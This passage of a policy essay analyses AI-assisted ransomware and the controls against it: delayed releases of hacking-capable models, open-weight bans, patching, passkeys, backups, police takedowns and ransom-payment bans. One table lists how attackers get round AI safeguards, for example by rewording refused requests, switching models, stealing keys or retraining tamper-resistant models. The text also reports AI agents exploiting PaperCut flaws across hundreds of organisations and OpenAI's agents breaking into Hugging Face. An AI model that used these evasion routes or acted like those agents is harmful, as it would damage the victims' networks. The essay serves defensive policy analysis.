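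Police operations against malware services have had a similar effect. Uren notes that three services came back after police disrupted them: SystemBC within three months, Bumblebee within about five and DanaBot within six. But criminals who relied on a disrupted service had to rebuild their methods around another. The security company Proofpoint also found that such operations spread distrust and made criminals stricter about who could buy malware.

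The known cases probably make safeguards look weaker than they are. Investigators recover files from attackers who kept going, while someone who gave up after a few refusals leaves no victim to investigate. The people who give up are probably mostly amateurs, though, since a ransomware affiliate who can earn hundreds of thousands of dollars from one ransom has good reason to try again.

### What is a delay worth?

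A control that eventually fails can still be worthwhile if it gives defenders time to find and fix flaws first. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview on 7 April. After 140 days, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which did nearly as well as Mythos Preview on some tests of building exploits. Fasano and colleagues say that Glasswing's members used their head start to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software.

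Finding a flaw protects nobody until the software's maker fixes it and users install the fix:

time to spare = delay − time to find − time to fix − time to install

Suppose these steps take 30, 60 and 30 days, or 120 days in total. With a delay of 140 days, users are safe 20 days before attackers get a similar model. With a delay of 11 days, users aren't safe until 109 days after attackers get one. Real times vary enormously, but the example shows why the same policy can be valuable when the delay is five months and nearly useless when it is two weeks.

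Fixing software flaws now takes longer than finding them. Anthropic's models found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and Mozilla classed 14 of them as high severity. Chmura warned that known but unfixed flaws would accumulate as AI found them faster than people could deal with them. Mozilla has experienced security staff, but many widely used open-source programs depend on a few volunteers.

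Releasing a fix can also help criminals, who can use a model such as GLM-5.3 to turn the fix into an exploit before everyone has installed it. A rush of fixes could therefore put organisations that are slow to install them at greater risk before it makes everyone safer.

The delay matters less for ordinary ransomware attacks, which usually start with a stolen password or an outdated device. A group like Cl0p, which depends on flaws nobody has fixed, would lose more if defenders found those flaws first.

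### Should governments restrict open-weight releases?

The case for restrictions is that nobody can undo a release. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned in August that open-weight models with near-frontier hacking skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Fasano and colleagues make a similar argument about GLM-5.3.

OpenAI and Anthropic sell closed models that compete with these. Lawfare cites a source close to the Trump administration who said leading AI companies or their allies lobbied for a ban every three to five months. Their commercial interest is a reason to check their evidence against independent tests, such as CAISI's, but not to dismiss it.

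The best argument against restrictions is that defenders need these models too. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company turned to GLM-5.2 to investigate because safeguards on American frontier models had blocked its requests. Hugging Face might have avoided the problem by registering for a vetted programme beforehand, but many organisations won't register until they are under attack, when they can't wait for approval. The June order also showed that even paying customers can lose access to a closed model overnight. Nobody can take away a model that runs on the user's own machine, although Vonk, who often recommends such models, concedes that this also helps people who want to misuse them.

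Some commentators also question how much harm open-weight models have done. Lambert argued in *Interconnects* in April that the backlash after Mythos combined too many unknowns. According to Blanco, he also thinks the lack of serious attacks publicly tied to GLM-5.3 weakens the case for a ban, although such attacks would be hard to trace. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests the alarm may exceed the threat because Kimi K3 didn't achieve the most severe result on any of 41 browser flaws in July. But two months later, Anthropic reported that GLM-5.3 had built complete exploits on the same benchmark, so Kimi K3's failure is now weak evidence that the threat is overstated.

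An American ban would be hard to enforce on the models that matter most, because Chinese companies publish them. It would probably hurt defenders more than ransomware groups, since American hospitals and security companies would have to obey it and criminals would ignore it.

A delay agreed with the Chinese developers would be more useful. Governments could test each model before its release and ask for a delay of several months only if it was much better at attacks than any model already available to download. Defenders would keep their current models, including GLM-5.2, which was evidently good enough for Hugging Face's investigation. Criminals would keep theirs too, so the agreement could slow improvements in their capabilities but couldn't remove the capabilities they already have. Z.ai's 11-day wait shows that at least one Chinese company will accept a short delay, but it doesn't show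 that any would accept one of several months.

The table compares the controls. The delays are rough judgements for a capable ransomware group, and an amateur might take much longer.

| Control | Route it affects | How a group gets round it | Likely delay | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals and filters | Commercial services | Rewords requests or changes model | Minutes to days | Some security and coding requests fail |
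| Monitoring and bans | Commercial services | Gets another account or key | Hours to days, with evidence left behind | Developers keep their data |
| Vetted access | The best closed models | Steals an approved login or waits for a similar open-weight model | Around four to seven months | Smaller defenders miss out |
| The June 2026 order | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Uses another model | Almost none | Everyone lost both models for over two weeks |
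| Spending limits and short-lived keys | Stolen keys and some resellers | Steals more keys or pays | Days | Occasional interruptions |
| Security of weights | Theft | Bribes staff or attacks a supplier | Months or longer | Slower work for developers' staff |
| Delayed release | Downloaded models | Waits | 11 days for GLM-5.3 | Later access |
| Tamper-resistant training | Altered open-weight models | Retrains the model or supplies the missing information | Probably days for hacking | Possible loss of useful knowledge |
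| Removal by hosting sites | Uncensored models | Finds a copy or alters the official weights | Days | Researchers and testers lose useful models |
| Checks by sellers of computing power | Training, and running models privately | Uses a front company or bulletproof host | Months for training, days for running a model | Paperwork and less privacy |

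## Which defences work whatever model the attacker uses?

Installing security updates quickly, phishing-resistant logins, separated networks, protected backups and fast responses to alerts can hinder an attacker who uses Claude, a downloaded model or no AI at all. These defences are especially useful against criminals, who need to make a profit and can attack someone else, whereas a state that wants one ministry's files will keep trying. In the break-ins that Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, investigated in 2025, intruders typically went unnoticed for 14 days across all cases, but for 122 days in cases of spying or undercover North Korean IT workers (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*).

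### What an attack has to earn

A ransomware group's expected profit from attacking an organisation is roughly:

expected profit = chance of entry × chance of payment × payment − cost of the attempt

Here "entry" means getting enough control of a network to make a serious threat. All the figures in this example are assumptions. Suppose a group has a 5% chance of getting into a small firm, 20% of victims pay, and the firm would pay $10,000:

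5% × 20% × $10,000 = $100

If a skilled attacker's time makes each attempt cost $2,000, the group loses an average of $1,900 per attempt, and it would lose money even if every victim paid. If an agent cuts the cost to $50, about twice what the retail attacker spent on models to examine a target, the group makes an average of $50 per attempt.

A large firm might pay $1 million, but suppose the chance of getting in is only 2%. The table shows the average profit per attempt.

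| Victim and cost of the attempt | 20% of victims pay | 10% of victims pay |
|---|---|---|
| Small firm, $2,000 | −$1,900 | −$1,950 |
| Small firm, $50 | $50 | $0 |
| Large firm, $2,000 | $2,000 | $0 |
| Large firm, $50 | $3,950 | $1,950 |

*The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an essay for the investment firm a16z, argues that small organisations used to escape hands-on attacks because they weren't worth anybody's time. Cheap agents remove much of that protection, but they don't make up for victims who refuse to pay. Once an attempt costs $50, the attacker can save at most another $50 per attempt, while halving the share of victims who pay costs it $2,000 per attempt on a large firm.

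The example leaves out the work that follows a break-in. If negotiating and laundering took $500 of a person's time for each network the group entered, that would add an average of $25 to the cost of each attempt on a small firm and halve the profit. Attacking small firms in bulk is therefore worthwhile only if AI can do much of that work too.

A firm that improves its security may just divert attackers to a weaker firm. But when many firms improve their security, attackers' average chance of getting in falls, and attacking firms becomes less profitable overall.

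### Fixing flaws before attackers use them

On 22 June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) warned business leaders that AI would transform cyberattacks within months rather than years. The Five Eyes cyber security agencies' *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026) recommends five actions:

1. Disconnect systems that don't need to be reachable from outside.
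2. Install security fixes faster.
3. Deal with old systems that no longer get fixes.
4. Limit who can log in to important systems, and check them properly.
5. Practise responding to a break-in before one happens.

The agencies acknowledged that none of this was new, only more urgent. An attack two months later showed how little time organisations may have.

PaperCut, a maker of print-management software, published a warning about flaws in its products on 27 August. Four days later, an attacker who probably spoke Russian began using AI agents to exploit two of them. According to GreyNoise, a company that monitors attacks across the internet, the attacker started with an empty workspace and made the first break-in just under four hours later. The next day, the agents got into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. They eventually compromised at least 440 servers at 395 identified organisations, many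 of them schools. The agents used a DeepSeek model, so better safeguards at OpenAI or Anthropic wouldn't have stopped them.

Anyone who had installed PaperCut's fix within three days would have been safe from this campaign, but most organisations take much longer. The median time to fix a flaw rose from 32 to 43 days in the telecoms company Verizon's yearly study of data breaches, according to Information Security Buzz. After a week, 60 to 70% of the flaws that attackers were known to be using were still unfixed, even at well-run organisations. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that software flaws had become the most common way in, accounting for 31% of breaches.

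Estimates of how quickly attackers use a new flaw vary enormously because researchers measure different things.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Google: average time from a fix's release to exploitation | −1 day (2024) | −7 days (2025) |
| Rapid7: median time from publication to the US government's list of exploited flaws | 8.5 days (2024) | 5 days (2025) |
| VulnCheck: median time from publication to known exploitation | 120 days (2025) | 80 days (first half of 2026) |
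| VulnCheck: share exploited by the day of publication | 29% (2025) | 23% (first half of 2026) |

Google's average time from the release of a fix to the first attack was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. It is now negative because attackers often use a flaw before a fix exists. A few flaws that spies exploited for months before a fix could lower such an average a lot. The shorter interval that Rapid7 (2026) found depends partly on how fast officials update their list.

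*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), from the security company VulnCheck, has the only figures here for 2026. It examines 495 flaws that attackers were first known to have exploited in the first half of the year. The typical delay before an attack shrank by a third, but the share of flaws exploited immediately fell. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within a month of publication, roughly as many as in earlier periods, even though the number of published flaws had jumped. Garrity concludes that people have exaggerated AI's effect so far. The report covers the period before Z.ai released GLM-5.3 and before the PaperCut attacks.

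Later figures from Google are more worrying. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026) reports that Google counted 141 exploited flaws between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose by about two-thirds. Google attributes the increase mainly to attackers quickly using flaws that already had fixes, which makes faster patching more valuable. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reports that in November Google also found an AI system designed to study fixes and produce working attacks from them.

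Organisations can't fix everything at that speed. The number of flaws published each month doubled between January and August, to 10,740. Garrity points to a US government directive that ranks flaws by risk and sets deadlines as short as three days for the worst. Ranking them makes sense because attackers use only a small share of flaws. Attackers were known to have used only 14 of the 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI's help.

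Patching doesn't help when no fix exists. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a programmer whose agents found an unpublished flaw from only a rough idea of what it was about. When news of two flaws in PHP, a language that many websites use, leaked in October, attackers were trying to exploit them 12 hours before the fix came out. The agencies' first recommendation protects better in such cases, because an agent can't attack a server it can't reach. This isn't an option for a public website, which has to stay reachable, but it usually is for an office print server.

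### Making stolen passwords useless

Many agent-run attacks, including Aur0ra's, start with a stolen password rather than a software flaw. A security key or passkey blocks this step. It proves the user's identity only to the genuine website, so an employee has no code to type into a fake page or read out to a caller.

This matters more as criminals move from email to the telephone. Voice phishing accounted for 11% of the break-ins Mandiant investigated in 2025, compared with 6% for email phishing. Callers often persuade a company's help desk to let them past ordinary two-step logins.

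A phishing campaign in the summer of 2022 came close to a natural experiment. The attackers texted employees of two technology companies, Twilio and Cloudflare, and obtained passwords at both. They got into Twilio. At Cloudflare, three employees typed their passwords into a fake page, but the attackers couldn't log in because every employee had to use a security key.

Even with security keys, a thief with a stolen session token can often skip the login, and a careless help desk may register a new key for an impostor. Small firms may also have old software that accepts only a password.

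### Containing an intruder

Once an agent is inside a network, it has to move from the first machine to more important ones. Separated networks and limited permissions can prevent this. In the PaperCut campaign, the agents collected passwords from 280 of the 440 servers and deeper system secrets from 147, but the attacker took full control of only 12 organisations' networks.

Better defences probably account for only part of that drop, because the attacker didn't follow up on every break-in. Where attacks succeeded, some victims had given the print server far more power over the network than it needed, and others hadn't installed fixes for Windows flaws from 2021. One American high school lost control of its network seven minutes after the break-in.

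Backups weaken the next step, the demand for payment. A victim that can restore its files doesn't need to buy them back, so ransomware groups now try to destroy backups first. Mandiant recommends keeping backups outside a company's main account system, in storage that nobody can alter, so that even an agent with an administrator's password can't delete them.

In a 2024 survey for the security company Sophos, 67% of ransomware victims whose backups the attackers had damaged paid the ransom, compared with 36% of those whose backups had survived. Companies that protect their backups are probably better prepared in other ways too, so backups may not explain the whole difference. Backups also don't stop attackers from threatening to publish stolen data. Testing backups is important because a company that finds out during an attack that restoring its systems will take a month may pay anyway.

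Alerts can stop an attack at any of these stages, but only if somebody acts on them quickly. The typical time for one criminal group to hand its access to another after a break-in fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. A minor malware alert may therefore be the only warning before a ransomware attack. In the PaperCut campaign, the attacker needed between five minutes and two and a half hours to gain full control after first trying to, so an alert that nobody reads until morning is nearly useless.

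Sophos concluded from the Aur0ra attacks that patching, phishing-resistant logins and watching for alerts still work if defenders respond quickly, Markovic reports. Sophos sells this kind of monitoring, but its claim is believable because agents retry failed commands many times and sometimes break things, which gives defenders more to notice than a careful human attacker would. Small organisations can't usually staff a night shift, but they can pay a monitoring company or let software disconnect suspicious machines automatically.

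### What police takedowns achieve

Police can also cut a group's profits by raising its costs and driving away its partners. In February 2024, police from several countries took over LockBit's website and servers. LockBit had a new leak site within a week, but much of its business didn't come back. In May, Britain's National Crime Agency said LockBit's active affiliates had fallen from 194 to 69 and its monthly attacks in Britain were down by 73%. Chainalysis found that payments to LockBit fell by about 79% in the second half of 2024.

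These figures overstate the effect on ransomware as a whole, because affiliates could join other services. But total payments also fell by over a quarter that year. Police may have contributed by revealing that LockBit kept the data of victims who had paid, which gave later victims of any group a reason not to pay.

Operation Endgame, a series of international police operations that began in 2024, has concentrated on the services that ransomware groups depend on. In June 2026, it disrupted SocGholish, a network of hacked websites that offered visitors fake software updates. The police took down 106 servers and domains and cleaned 14,971 websites. Some disrupted services came back within months, but Uren notes that the police have sometimes disrupted them again. Rhadamanthys, a program for stealing passwords, gained customers when the police disrupted its competitors, but they took it down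 as well in November 2025.

Takedowns have also helped break the market into smaller groups. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* (2026) lists this fragmentation among the reasons Chainalysis gives for lower ransomware income in 2025. Smaller groups have less money for exploits or AI projects, though cheap agents could help a group of two or three people survive.

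### Sanctions, hosting and laundering

Sanctions can make victims less likely to pay, because paying a sanctioned criminal may be illegal. Britain has sanctioned 63 Russian-speaking ransomware criminals since 2024, but did not open its first investigation into a suspected breach of cyber sanctions until 2026. Criminals can also evade sanctions by hiding who they are. After the United States sanctioned the Russian group Evil Corp in 2019, its members kept renaming their ransomware. By 2022, Mandiant had linked some of them to attacks with LockBit, which let them look like any other LockBit affiliate.

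Action against hosting firms and launderers could affect many groups at once, since ransomware affiliates, scammers and some state hackers use the same suppliers. Chainalysis considers this shared infrastructure the most important target. But the suppliers recover. In March 2025, American and European authorities seized the website and servers of Garantex, a Russian exchange that laundered ransom money. Its staff moved customers to a new exchange called Grinex, which the US Treasury sanctioned that August. Criminals who switch suppliers still face delays, higher fees and the risk that the new supplier will cheat them. A group that uses AI agents needs servers and money laundering as much as any other, so it faces these problems whichever model it uses.

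### Would a ban on ransom payments help?

Britain plans to ban ransom payments by public bodies, including hospitals, schools and councils, and by operators of critical infrastructure such as power stations. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026) announced this on 3 December 2026, along with £90 million to help small and medium-sized businesses. The government intends to include the ban in its forthcoming National Security Bill. North Carolina and Florida already forbid their public bodies to pay ransoms, although the British government calls its ban the first of its kind.

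The plan is weaker than the one the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, put out for consultation in January 2025. That version included a system for preventing payments, which would have required victims outside the banned sectors to tell officials before paying. Martin (2026), in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*, found no mention of this system in the new announcement. Medium and large organisations will have to report an attack within 72 hours and again after 28 days, but officials will learn of a payment only after the victim has made it.

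Critics doubt that the ban will protect hospitals in particular. Most ransomware groups attack whatever they can get into, and the government won't publish a full list of the infrastructure operators the ban covers. A spokesperson didn't answer when Martin asked how the ban would deter attackers who can't tell whether a victim is allowed to pay.

Such a ban could still make attacks less profitable on average. Suppose it covered one in five British victims, all of them obeyed, and they would otherwise have paid as often as everyone else. The overall payment rate in the earlier example would fall from 20% to 16%, and the average profit from attacking a small firm with an agent would fall from $50 to $30. The real effect would be smaller if the banned organisations rarely pay anyway, as is already true of British government departments. A ban in one country would barely affect the profits of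 groups that attack many.

A ban on ransom payments would hurt victims who can't recover quickly. TechRepublic's *UK Plan to Ban Ransomware Payments Moves Forward* describes the 2024 attack on Synnovis, which runs blood tests for London hospitals. The attack contributed to one patient's death and harmed dozens of others. Paying doesn't guarantee a fast recovery, but a hospital that isn't allowed to pay loses one option in an emergency. Negotiators also told TechRepublic that some criminals might respond to a ban with more aggressive or personal threats. A ban is much easier to justify for organisations that can restore their systems from backups, so the government should pay for backups before the ban takes effect.
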